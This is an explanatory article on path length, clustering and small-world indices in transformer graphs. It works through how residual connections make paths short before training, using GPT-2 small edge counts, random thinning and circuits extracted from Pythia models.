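# Short path lengths in transformer graphs: what residual connections fix in advance and what training can change

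## What do path length and "small world" mean for a transformer?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, is a stack of layers that each contain smaller computing units. Researchers can study it as a network by treating the units as points, drawing lines between those that pass information to each other or behave alike, and measuring the result with tools built for social networks, power grids and brains. One of the most common measurements is path length, the number of lines on the shortest route between two points. A network is called a "small world" when its points are tightly clustered but still only a few steps apart.

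Neuroscientists have looked for small worlds in brains for about two decades, and some AI researchers now look for them in language models. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with a higher small-world score do better on reasoning problems. But a transformer's design puts its units close together before the model has learned anything. The more of a short path the design fixed in advance, the less the path reveals about learning.

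### Measuring a graph by hand

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. For example, a graph with five nodes, numbered 1 to 5, could have the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, which form a triangle with a tail. Density is the share of node pairs that are joined by an edge. Five nodes make ten pairs, counting 1–2 and 2–1 as the same pair, so this graph's five edges give it a density of 0.5.

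The distance between two nodes is the smallest number of edges on any route from one to the other. In the example, five pairs are at distance 1, three pairs (1–4, 2–4 and 3–5) are at distance 2, and two pairs (1–5 and 2–5) are at distance 3. The characteristic path length, L, is the mean of these distances, (5×1 + 3×2 + 2×3)/10 = 1.7.

The clustering coefficient, C, measures how often two neighbours of a node are also joined to each other, forming a triangle. Each node's score is the share of its neighbour pairs that have an edge between them. Nodes 1 and 2 each have two neighbours, which share an edge, so both score 1. Node 3 has three neighbour pairs, of which only 1–2 has an edge, so it scores 1/3. Node 4 scores 0. Node 5 has a single neighbour and scores 0 by convention. The mean over the five nodes gives C = 0.47.

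If we delete the edge 4–5, L becomes infinite because node 5 can no longer be reached. The usual remedy is to average only over pairs that still have a route, but then L falls from 1.7 to 1.33, and the graph seems tighter because it has lost its most remote node. Latora and Marchiori, in *Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. Global efficiency, E, is the mean of one divided by the distance over all pairs, and a pair without a route counts as zero. For the original five edges, E = (5 + 3/2 + 2/3)/10 = 0.72. Without the edge 4–5, E drops to 0.5, as it should when the graph loses a connection.

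Edges can also be one-way, and in a transformer they usually are, since information runs from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose every edge in the example becomes an arrow from the lower number to the higher. There are now twenty ordered pairs, because 1→2 and 2→1 are different pairs, and the density is 0.25. Half of the ordered pairs have no route along the arrows and contribute nothing to E, which falls to 0.36. L, averaged over the pairs that have a route, is still 1.7. Density and efficiency values are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they were calculated over ordered or unordered pairs.

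### The small-world experiment

In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz studied graphs that fall between perfectly regular and random. They started with a ring of 1,000 nodes, each joined to its ten nearest neighbours. Such a ring has many triangles, but getting to the far side takes many steps. They then went through the edges one by one and, with probability p, moved one end of each edge to a node picked at random. The ring is unchanged at p = 0 and the graph is random at p = 1, while the numbers of nodes and edges stay the same throughout.

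For n nodes and k edges per node, the standard approximations give the ring an L of about n/2k, here 50, and a C of about 0.67. They give the random graph an L of about ln n/ln k, here 3, and a C of about k/n, here 0.01. As p rises, the first few rewirings sharply reduce L but hardly change C.

This happens because one long-range edge shortens paths for the two nodes it joins, their neighbours, and their neighbours' neighbours, while taking that edge out of its old neighbourhood removes only a few triangles. Latora and Marchiori repeated the exercise with twenty neighbours per node. With about one edge in ten rewired, global efficiency had nearly reached the random graph's 0.4, while local efficiency, their counterpart of clustering, had fallen only slightly from the ring's 0.82.

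The result requires a sparse graph, with far fewer edges per node than there are nodes, and new edges that join nodes that would otherwise be far apart. If all the nodes were already close together, adding shortcuts would do little to reduce path lengths.

### An index and its denominator

"High" clustering and "short" paths need a standard of comparison. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network ‘Small-World-Ness’*, took random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges and folded both comparisons into one figure, which they call S and most later work calls σ:

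σ = (C/C_rand) / (L/L_rand)

C_rand and L_rand are the values for the random graphs. By this definition, a network is a small world if σ exceeds 1. The review *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain* gives a typical example, a graph of 54 cortical regions built from the brain scans of 124 people. Its clustering was 2.36 times the random value and its path length was 1.15 times the random value, so σ was 2.04.

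A second version replaces path length with efficiency:

(C/C_rand) · (E/E_rand)

E increases as distances decrease, so this version multiplies by E instead of dividing by path length, as σ does. It also works for graphs with disconnected parts. Huang and colleagues use it for language models.

Both figures are less absolute than the threshold of 1 suggests, partly because σ depends on density. Only one graph on five nodes has all ten edges, so its random counterpart is the same graph, and σ is 1 whatever the graph is used for. Humphries and Gurney point out that, more generally, as density approaches 1, C and L both approach 1 in the real graph and in the random ones, and the index loses its meaning. In their simulations on rings of 1,000 nodes, the index fell as they added edges. Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2016), in *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks*, designed a replacement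 partly because of this dependence on density.

The index also depends on network size. Across 27 real networks, Humphries and Gurney found that it grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes. This would be expected if the number of edges per node stays roughly constant, because C_rand is then about k/n and shrinks as the network grows. A larger model could therefore score higher than a smaller one without being organised any differently. The choice of clustering formula can also change whether a network counts as small-world. One freshwater food web in their set scores 0.74 with the coefficient defined above and 1.7 with a variant that counts triangles over the whole graph.

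The analyst's largest freedom, though, is in choosing the random graphs. They serve as a null model, keeping some properties of the real graph and randomizing everything else. If the random graphs show the same clustering or path length as the real one, the properties they keep are enough to explain it. The result therefore depends on which properties the analyst chooses to keep.

The five-node graph is small enough to check this exhaustively. There are 252 ways to place five edges among five numbered nodes. Averaged over all of them, C is 0.32 and L (over connected pairs) is 1.56, which gives the triangle with a tail a σ of 1.33. Only six of the 252 give every node the same number of edges as in the original graph. Averaged over those six, C is 0.23 and L is 1.65, so σ for the same graph rises to 1.94, and the efficiency version rises from 1.46 to 1.98.

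The effect is much larger in a real brain network. Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014), in *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, examined a map of 998 cortical regions and 17,865 connections. Compared with random graphs that kept each region's number of connections, the efficiency version of the score was about 7.5. Because brains have to fit into skulls and long fibres use a lot of resources, they also built random networks that preserved the total length of wiring at each region, and others with even shorter wiring. Dividing by the averages for those networks instead lowers the brain's score to about 1.3 and 1.0, respectively (calculated here from their published values). Samu and colleagues conclude that wiring constraints account for much of the cortex's small-world character, though some clustering remains beyond what the length of the wiring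 would require.

Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters of Structural Correlation Networks*, show that comparisons between groups can also depend on the null model. They compared survivors of childhood leukaemia with healthy controls, using three null models. At some densities, the choice of null model determined which group appeared to have longer paths relative to random graphs. None of those path-length differences reached statistical significance, so the result is a warning about the method rather than a finding about the patients. The warning is still serious, because it suggests that a flaw in the denominator may not cancel out even when two networks share it.

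### A transformer as a graph

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This lookup is called the embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the design in which each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, now usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An output layer then turns the last layer's vectors into predictions.

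Attention moves information between positions in the text, while the MLP works on each position separately. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions from a "query" vector at the position it is updating and a "key" vector at the position it might draw on. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, with zero weight on every later position, and outputs a weighted sum of vectors computed from the current and earlier positions. Each layer has several heads, each with its own parameters. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) defines the attention block as the sum of its heads.

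What matters most for path length is how these parts hand on their results. They do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. The blog post *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* writes the step as

x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)

where x_l is the vector at depth l and F_l is everything that the layer at that depth computes, attention and MLP together. The "x_l +" is the residual connection. Apply the rule three times:

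x_3 = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1) + F_2(x_2)

The vector x_3 contains the output of layer 0 and the original embedding x_0 as separate terms, so layer 3 can take input from either of them directly. In a plain chain, where x_{l+1} = F_l(x_l), the output of layer 0 reaches layer 3 only after layers 1 and 2 have each transformed it, so the path has three edges instead of one.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, call this running sum the residual stream. Transformers also rescale their vectors, a step known as layer normalisation. The 2017 design rescales the running sum itself after each addition, so the equation doesn't hold exactly. Most recent language models rescale only the input to each part, which leaves the sum unchanged, so the equation holds exactly for them. In both designs, the earlier outputs stay in the sum.

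The blog post takes the vectors at successive depths as its nodes. A finer graph has a node for each attention head, each MLP, the embedding and the output layer. A component that adds to the residual stream is a writer, and a later component that takes input from the stream is a reader. Distance in such a graph is measured through the depth of the model, not by how far apart two words are in the text.

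Researchers draw the edges in three ways. Some draw an edge where the weights let a writer's output affect a reader's input, which they can establish without running the model on any text. Others intervene by removing or altering what a writer adds to the stream, and draw an edge if the reader's activity changes. Others record the components' activity over many inputs and join those with similar activity, as Huang and colleagues do with attention heads. The first two methods give one-way edges and ordered pairs. Similarity has no direction, and two components can behave alike without either influencing the other, so an L from a similarity graph and an L from an intervention graph measure different things even in the same model.

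Suppose such a graph of a trained model has an L of 1.5. Training may have built efficient routes between components that use each other's results. Or L may already have been about 1.5 before training, when the weights were random, because the residual connections (the "x_l +" in the design) gave almost every component a direct line to the later ones. L could also have started at a different value and moved to 1.5 during training, in which case the change needs an explanation even if the general level does not. We can't tell these cases apart from the final value alone, so the comparison has to begin with L in an untrained transformer of the same shape.

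## How short are the paths before any training?

A transformer's design determines which components can read from which, and training never changes this. We can work out L for an untrained model by hand, starting from the sum in the previous section. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) writes this sum with one term per sublayer (an attention part or an MLP). The stream x_l after l sublayers is the embedding e plus the outputs δ_1 to δ_l, and each attention output splits into one term per head.

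A reader begins by multiplying the sum by an input matrix, W_in. Multiplying a sum is the same as multiplying each term and adding up the results:

W_in x_l = W_in e + W_in δ_1 + … + W_in δ_l

A writer ends by multiplying by its own output matrix, W_out, so its contribution to the reader contains the product W_in W_out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this product the "virtual weights" between the two. Layer 12 receives the output of layer 1 through one such product, just as it receives the output of layer 11. In the graph, each term of the sum is an edge from a writer to a reader.

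The rescaling step before each reader doesn't remove any edges. Apart from fixed adjustments that can go into the weights, it divides the whole sum by a single number, so the terms keep their proportions. An edge disappears only if W_in W_out is exactly zero, which practically never happens with random weights. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every eligible pair from 0 to 1 by how well the writer's output directions line up with the reader's input directions. For randomly oriented pairs, the squared score averages one divided by the number of dimensions in the stream, which is 1/768 in GPT-2 small. These links are weak, but they still exist, and whether they should count as much as strong ones is a question for weighted paths.

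*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) reasonably objects to reading the sum this way. The output of layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 30, but layer 30 can't pick it out, and the information has to survive every addition in between. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase what earlier components wrote by adding its negative. Even then, the original term stays in the sum. Later components receive the term and its negative through separate edges, and the two cancel. An eligible edge therefore shows that a direct route exists without showing how much useful information arrives through it.

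### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, draw a two-layer model with six nodes: the embedded input, two attention blocks, two MLPs and the final readout. Every node feeds every later one, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges. Each unordered pair of nodes therefore has an edge, so L and C are both 1.

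They trained this model on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Depending on the number of chains and the length of training, the model learned one of four methods, two that memorise the training chains and two that generalise to unseen ones. All four run on the same 15 eligible edges, so no statistic of the eligible graph can distinguish a model that memorises from one that generalises.

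GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Adding the embedding and the output layer makes 144 + 12 + 2 = 158 nodes, and 158 × 157/2 = 12,403 unordered pairs. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output. This excludes 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs per layer, or 792 in all. The other 11,611 pairs are eligible edges, including those between a head and the MLP of its own layer, because the MLP runs after the heads. The density is therefore 0.936, or 0.468 over ordered pairs.

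If we follow the arrows, every reachable pair already has an edge, so L is exactly 1. If we ignore direction, two heads in the same layer are two steps apart, through any component outside their group, and

L = (11,611 × 1 + 792 × 2)/12,403 = 1.064

The mean clustering coefficient over all 158 nodes is C = 0.932. A head has 146 neighbours, which form 10,585 pairs. Across the other 11 layers, 726 of these pairs consist of two heads in the same layer and so have no edge, which gives the head a coefficient of 0.931. Each of the 14 remaining nodes is connected to all 157 others and has a coefficient of 0.935.

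Papers on GPT-2 small usually quote a much larger number of edges, 32,491. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives the calculation behind it. A head uses the residual stream as input for its query, its key, and its value (the vector it passes on). Researchers who want to cut these inputs separately count three edges where the count above has one.

| Writer and reader | Eligible pairs | Edges with query, key and value separate |
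|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 9,504 | 28,512 |
| Embedding or MLP to head | 936 | 2,808 |
| Head to MLP | 936 | 936 |
| Embedding or MLP to MLP | 78 | 78 |
| Any component to output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 11,611 | 32,491 |

Tripling the 10,440 edges that lead into heads accounts for the whole difference. Three parallel edges between two nodes make no path shorter than one edge does, so L is the same under either count. (*Optimal ablation for interpretability* also gives the number of nodes as 156, but its own formula yields 158.)

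### The same components without skips

To see what the residual connections contribute, suppose each sublayer takes input only from the one before it. The embedding feeds the 12 heads of layer 1, those heads feed the layer's MLP, the MLP feeds the 12 heads of layer 2, and so on up to the output. The nodes are the same, and every pair that had a path between them still has one, but only 289 edges remain.

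The distance between two components is now the number of sublayers from one to the other. Two heads in neighbouring layers are two steps apart, and the embedding is 25 steps from the output, the longest distance in the graph. The distances over the 11,611 reachable pairs add up to 100,737 (82,368 between heads, 17,472 between a head and a non-head component, and 897 between non-head components), which gives a mean of 8.68.

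This gap widens as models get deeper. A model with 96 layers of 96 heads, the shape of GPT-3, would have a mean directed distance of 64.7 without skips, but still 1 with them.

The edge from the embedding to the output spans the whole model, but this short path can do little by itself. Elhage and colleagues show that it predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the most it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything that depends on earlier tokens has to go through at least one attention head.

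The direct edge is also one of many routes from embedding to output, though L depends only on the shortest. In each layer, a route can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26^12, or about 95 quadrillion, routes through the whole model.

### Short paths, but no small world

The eligible graph has both short paths and high clustering, but comparing it with random graphs shows that transformers are not small worlds by design.

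A random graph with 158 nodes and 11,611 edges has a clustering coefficient of about 0.936, the same as its density. Its path length is 1.064, identical to that of GPT-2 small. This is no coincidence. When no two nodes are more than two steps apart, every pair is at distance 1 or 2, and L is simply 2 minus the density. The small-world index is therefore

σ = (0.9318/0.9361)/(1.0639/1.0639) = 0.995

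which falls just short of the threshold of 1. The version with efficiency instead of path length gives 0.995 as well. GPT-2 small clusters slightly less than a random graph would, because the missing edges all fall within groups of same-layer heads.

The chain without skips is not a small world either. Its paths are long, and it has no triangles, because a component's neighbours are all one sublayer before or after it and none of them are linked to each other. Watts and Strogatz's ring had triangles from the start and needed only a few shortcuts to shorten its paths. In a transformer, the residual connections create both the triangles and the short distances. They add every shortcut that the order of the layers allows, about 40 times as many edges as the chain had.

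The architecture guarantees short paths but not a small world. A study that finds σ well above 1 in a trained transformer must have used a sparser graph than the full eligible graph, or a different kind of edge. Whether short paths are still automatic in that graph needs a separate calculation.

### What counts as a node

An L of 1 also depends on treating the components as nodes and the residual stream as the wiring between them. GPT-2 small can have much longer paths if we define the graph differently.

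*The hidden graphs behind residual connections* uses the states of the stream as nodes, one for the embedding and one after each layer, which makes 13 for GPT-2 small. The blog post draws an edge from each state to every later one, because the later state contains the earlier one as a term, and L is again 1. But each state can also be calculated from the previous one alone, so we can get x_3 from x_2 without looking up x_0. Drawing edges only between consecutive states gives a chain with an L of 4.67. Both graphs describe the same equation and differ only in whether copying a vector forward counts as a step.

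We can also include the successive states of the residual stream as nodes, alongside the components. A component then writes to one state, which passes to the next until another component reads it. In GPT-2 small, with a state after every sublayer, each distance between components is one step longer than in the chain without residual connections, so the mean is 9.68. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* removes the intermediate states from its graph and gives each component a separate input from every earlier component. This "residual rewrite" replaces long chains with single edges.

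A third option is to draw the stream as one hub, which matches the common description of it as a shared communication channel. Every component has an edge to the hub, so any two components are exactly two steps apart, and C is 0 because there are no triangles. A serious flaw is that the hub merges the stream at all depths into one node, which makes a head in layer 12 seem able to send information back to layer 1.

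The graph with only components as nodes seems best suited to counting the intermediaries between a writer and a reader. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream does no processing of its own, so the extra steps in the other graphs are copying and addition. But a path length is hard to interpret unless we know which graph it comes from.

Dividing the model more finely makes less difference. If we split each MLP of GPT-2 small into its 3,072 neurons, each of which reads and writes separately, the graph has 37,010 nodes and about 628 million eligible edges, close to the 630 million candidate connections that Wang counts. Directed L is still 1, and undirected L rises slightly, to 1.083, because neurons in the same layer can't read each other's outputs.

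The graph so far also has one node per component, however long the text is. If every component instead has a separate node at each token position, some paths become longer. Only heads take in information from other positions, so a writer reaches a head at a later position in one step, but reaches an MLP or the output layer there in two steps, going through a head. No reachable pair is more than two steps apart. For a text of ten tokens, L in GPT-2 small is 1.07, and it stays below 1.09 for texts of any length.

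The number of edges, however, grows quickly. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 590,000 for GPT-2 small on short sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something, and about 25.7 million for the larger Llama-3-8B. In its graph, links between positions only connect attention heads, so an MLP's output may need three steps to reach an MLP later in the text.

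The unrolled sum doesn't fix the distances in some graphs, such as those in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026). The nodes are the individual coordinates of the stream's vector, 4,096 of them in OLMo 3 7B. For each coordinate, Fernando and Guitchounts keep the 20 strongest correlations with other coordinates across a set of texts. To separate the effects of design from those of training, they ran the same analysis on OLMo before its first training step, when it had its final architecture but random weights.

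They grouped the coordinates into communities of closely linked nodes and tested whether these communities helped explain how small disturbances pass through a layer. In the untrained model, the communities did this better than random groups of the same size in all 32 layers, and the effect was larger than in any of the trained models. The graph's structure was therefore partly in place before training, even though its edges came from measured activity.

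### Other ways of wiring the layers

GPT-2 runs a layer's attention first and its MLP second. Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use to study training, runs both at once, so the MLP doesn't receive the output of the heads in its own layer. In a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, running both at once removes 12 edges per layer, or 144 in total, and leaves 11,467. Undirected L rises from 1.064 to 1.075, σ falls from 0.995 to 0.993, and directed L stays at exactly 1.

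Block design barely affects path length when there are residual connections. Without them, the parallel version's mean distance would be 4.39 instead of 8.68, because it has only 13 steps from embedding to output instead of 25.

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 change the residual path. Attention Residuals, from the Kimi team, replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. Each sublayer compares a learned query vector with all the earlier outputs to set their weights. The full version lets every sublayer select directly from the embedding and all earlier attention and MLP outputs (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). The weights come from a softmax, which produces only positive numbers, so no edge disappears. The eligible graph and L are therefore the same as for a standard transformer.

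The full version has to keep every earlier output in memory. Another version uses less memory by adding up the outputs within blocks of sublayers and assigning weights to the block totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large model that uses blocks of eight sublayers, equivalent to four ordinary layers. A reader in this model can't weight two outputs from the same finished block differently, but it still receives both as terms of a sum, so the distance between components is still 1. If we counted the block totals as nodes, the distance would be 2 for any writer in a finished block.

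Hyper-connections widen the residual stream into several parallel streams. Each sublayer takes a weighted mix of the streams as input and distributes its output among them, and the streams also mix between sublayers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts a version called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which restricts the mixing to keep signals stable across layers.

Unrolling the formulas that González-Martínez and colleagues give for this design produces another sum with one term per earlier output:

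input to sublayer l = (embedding term) + c_{1,l} δ_1 + c_{2,l} δ_2 + … + c_{l−1,l} δ_{l−1}

Each coefficient c_{i,l} is a single number that combines how sublayer i distributed its output, how the streams have mixed since, and how sublayer l weights them. In a standard transformer, every coefficient is 1. Here one could in principle be zero, for instance if sublayer i wrote only to the first stream, sublayer l read only from the second, and the two streams never mixed. Training could then remove an edge that the design allows, which makes the weights more interesting to study but doesn't change the eligible graph. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes, so they need some adjustment here.

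González-Martínez and colleagues propose their own design, which keeps the standard residual stream and adds a separate memory of earlier outputs. This gives most pairs a second direct connection, and L is again 1. All these designs are meant to give later layers better access to earlier ones, so it isn't surprising that none of them lengthens the paths. To lengthen them, a design would have to stop some readers from receiving some earlier outputs at all.

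*How does topology influence gradient propagation and model performance of deep networks* (Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu, 2019) studies networks with only some of the possible skips and explicitly calls them small worlds. It starts with layered networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, then gives each layer extra inputs from a limited number of randomly chosen neurons further back. The network is a chain like the one above if it has none of these extra inputs, and a DenseNet if it has all of them. In a DenseNet, an image-recognition design, each layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it. A transformer's eligible graph is at the DenseNet end of this range.

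Bhardwaj and colleagues call the networks in between small worlds because they built them by adding random long-range links to a regular lattice, as in the standard small-world models. But their lattice has no triangles, so every triangle in the finished network includes at least one random link. Unlike Watts and Strogatz's ring, their lattice therefore doesn't ensure high clustering. To know whether σ exceeds 1, we would have to measure it for each network.

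Bhardwaj and colleagues do show that wiring fixed before training can matter for performance. They defined NN-Mass, the density of the skips multiplied by the number of neurons, and trained networks of different depths with different numbers of skips. Among networks of the same width, those with similar NN-Mass reached similar accuracy even when their depth and number of parameters differed. The researchers then used NN-Mass to design smaller networks without training them first. This worked because the networks had different wiring, whereas a trained and an untrained copy of GPT-2 small have the same eligible graph.

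## Why do paths stay short after most edges are removed?

Researchers who draw graphs of trained models usually delete the edges that seem to matter least and study the rest, often a few percent of the eligible edges. A graph that sparse can have long paths, so short paths in the near-complete graph of GPT-2 small don't guarantee short paths after most edges are removed. For example, the chain without residual connections had only 289 edges, 2.5% as many as the eligible graph, and a mean distance of 8.68.

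But very few sets of 289 edges form a chain. If we delete nine-tenths of a transformer's edges without trying to build a chain, most pairs of components end up two or three steps apart.

### A floor set by density

Two nodes with an edge between them are at distance 1, and any other two nodes are at least 2 apart. Suppose a connected graph has edges between a share q of its unordered pairs. Then

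L ≥ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q

and, by the same reasoning,

E ≤ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = (1 + q)/2

The five-node graph from the first section has q = 0.5, so its L can't be below 1.5 and its E can't exceed 0.75. Its actual values are L = 1.7 and E = 0.72.

The eligible graph of GPT-2 small meets both limits exactly, because no two of its nodes are more than two steps apart. *Sizing the length of complex networks* (Zamora-López and Brasselet, 2018) shows that this holds for any graph with that property, however its edges are arranged. A single hub with an edge to every other node is enough to make L equal to 2 − q, wherever the remaining edges go.

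A low minimum for the average path length, L, doesn't guarantee short paths. Zamora-López and Brasselet also calculate the largest possible L. For a connected graph with 252 nodes and a density of 0.072, their formula gives about 71, compared with a minimum of 1.93. Explaining why paths stay short therefore requires knowing where graphs usually fall between these limits.

The density needed to keep paths short depends on the type of graph. In simulations with 1,000 nodes, random graphs reached the floor on path length at a density of about 0.08, while ring lattices like the one Watts and Strogatz started from reached it at about 0.5. Ring lattices need more edges because each node connects only to its nearest neighbors, whereas random edges can link nodes any distance apart. On a ring with density q, one step covers at most q/2 of the circle, so reaching the far side, half a circle away,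 takes about 1/q steps.

### Thinning GPT-2 small

Suppose we go through the eligible graph and keep each edge with probability p, regardless of what it connects. Take a writer and a reader with m components that could pass information between them. The direct edge is missing with probability 1 − p. A two-step route needs two surviving edges, so it fails with probability 1 − p². Routes through different intermediaries share no edges, so we can multiply the probabilities:

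P(distance of at most 2) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − p²)^m

*On the length of the shortest path in a sparse Barak-Erdős graph* (Mallein and Tesemnikov, 2021) uses the same calculation for random graphs whose nodes have a fixed order and whose edges all run forwards. A thinned transformer is almost such a graph, except that no edge can connect two heads in the same layer.

In GPT-2 small, any of the 156 other components can be an intermediate step between the embedding and the output. The table shows the chance that the embedding and output remain within two steps, and the expected L over all pairs when we ignore direction.

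| Share of edges kept | Embedding to output in at most two steps | L, ignoring direction | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 20% | 99.9% | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| 10% | 81% | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| 5% | 36% | about 2.7 | 1.95 |

We can delete 80% of the edges and L is still almost exactly 2 − q, so it carries no information beyond the number of edges. When fewer than about 10% of the edges remain, L starts to rise above this minimum because there are too few two-step routes. With 5% of the edges left, the embedding and the output have an average of 0.39 two-step routes between them but 1.4 three-step routes, so the distance usually grows by only one step.

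Larger models can lose an even greater share of their edges and still have short paths, because they have more possible intermediaries. Two-step routes become scarce when p, the share of edges kept, falls below about 1/√n, where n is the number of nodes. That threshold is about 8% for GPT-2 small and 1% for a model with the shape of GPT-3. If we keep 1% of the edges in both, the chance that a path of at most two steps connects embedding to output is 2.5% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one.

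Mallein and Tesemnikov prove that in large graphs the distance is three steps when p is between roughly 1/√n and n^(−2/3), four steps when p is somewhat smaller, and so on. These thresholds stay the same if the chance of an edge varies smoothly with the positions of its two ends, as long as it is never zero. A mild preference for links between nearby layers would therefore change the exact probabilities more than the typical number of steps.

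Edge direction makes a bigger difference. With 10% of the edges left, 39% of eligible pairs remain within two steps if we follow the arrows, compared with 77% of all pairs if we ignore them. The embedding and the output are the most likely pair to stay within two steps, because every other component lies between them. A head in layer 6 and a head in layer 7 have only one possible intermediary, the MLP of layer 6, so their chance of being within two steps is 11%. If they lose both the direct edge and the route through that MLP, no forward path connects them.

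Removing edges doesn't necessarily increase the directed L much, because L averages only over pairs that still have a route. Many pairs of neighbouring components no longer have one, so they drop out of the average. Global efficiency, E, counts these pairs as zero, but it must also be interpreted carefully because it can't exceed 0.5 when all edges run forwards. The full eligible graph of GPT-2 small has a directed L of 1, the shortest possible, but a directed E of 0.468, the lowest possible for its density. Averaging E over eligible pairs instead of all ordered pairs removes this contradiction and gives an E of 1.

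If enough edges are removed, no path connects even the embedding to the output. Mallein and Tesemnikov expect this to happen when p is around (ln n)/n, or 3% for GPT-2 small. *Last passage percolation and limit theorems in Barak-Erdős directed random graphs* (2023) explains why this happens after fewer deletions than in an undirected graph. In an undirected random graph, slightly more than one edge per node is enough to give two chosen nodes some chance of being connected by a path, however large the graph. If all edges run forwards, no fixed number of edges per node is enough, because the chance of a path from the first node to the last falls towards zero as the graph grows.

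### Seventy-five circuits from trained models

In practice, researchers delete edges to find a circuit, a small part of the model's graph that can do a particular task almost as well as the whole model, so they don't choose the edges at random. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models and published statistics of the circuits' graphs, which we can compare with the floor.

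In the copying task, the model receives five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, and must predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in Pythia's training data, and for a fifth condition they sampled from all four in proportion to frequency. They repeated the extraction three times for each model and condition.

They used ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. It replaces what a writer sends to a reader with the value from a corrupted text, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the model's prediction changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The share of edges that remained ranged from 31% in the smallest model to 2.8% in the largest. With only these edges intact, the models kept 84% to 98% of their original accuracy on average.

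To compare L with the floor, we need q, the density over unordered pairs. Bayat Makou and colleagues define density as the share of possible directed edges, but they ignore direction when they measure L and C. Since no edge in a transformer runs backwards, q is twice their density. Their edge counts imply that they included only components with at least one surviving edge, about 53 of 56 in Pythia-70m and 252 of 410 in Pythia-1.4b.

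| Model | Edges kept | Directed density | C | L | Floor, 2 − q | L with random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.150 | 0.714 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.079 | 0.703 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 1.87 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.041 | 0.685 | 2.02 | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.065 | 0.564 | 2.12 | 1.87 | 1.99 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.036 | 0.543 | 2.22 | 1.93 | 2.18 |

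The last two columns are calculated here from the published averages. The final one uses the thinning formula for a graph with the same number of nodes and density but randomly placed edges.

In Pythia-70m, L is 0.01 above the floor. The gap is wider in the other models, up to 0.29, but randomly chosen edges would produce most of it, except in Pythia-1b, where L is 0.13 longer than random edges would give. ACDC chose its edges because they mattered for copying, yet the path lengths are close to those of random graphs.

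In the comparison between conditions, differences between the models accounted for 93% of the variation in density, 68% in clustering, and 64% in diameter (the longest distance in the graph). Word frequency had no significant effect on any of these measures. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions made up only 15% of an average circuit, so most of the edges could change while the summary statistics stayed much the same.

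This doesn't mean that the architecture explains 93% of the variation, because the models also differ in their training and in the deletion threshold that Bayat Makou and colleagues chose for each one. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, and so moved the floor too. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same eligible graph, with 24 layers of 16 heads and 80,581 edges, but their circuits have an L of 2.02 and 2.22. Even with random edges, we would expect fewer surviving components and a slightly lower density to produce 0.14 of this 0.20 difference. The remaining 0.06 could come from training, but that is a small difference to base a theory on.

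### Where the clustering comes from

Removing edges at random lowers clustering, even though paths stay short. An edge between two neighbours of a node survives with the same probability p as any other edge, so the clustering coefficient C falls in proportion to density. Keeping 10% of GPT-2 small's edges gives a C of about 0.093 and a density of 0.094, and the small-world index remains just under 1.

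The Pythia circuits have a clustering coefficient C between 2.4 and 8.4 times their density. Their small-world coefficient σ, measured against random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges, is therefore roughly between 2.4 and 8.5, well above the threshold of 1. Nearly all of the excess comes from clustering, because path lengths are almost the same as in the random graphs. The circuits would count as small worlds by this measure, but it doesn't show whether training made them so.

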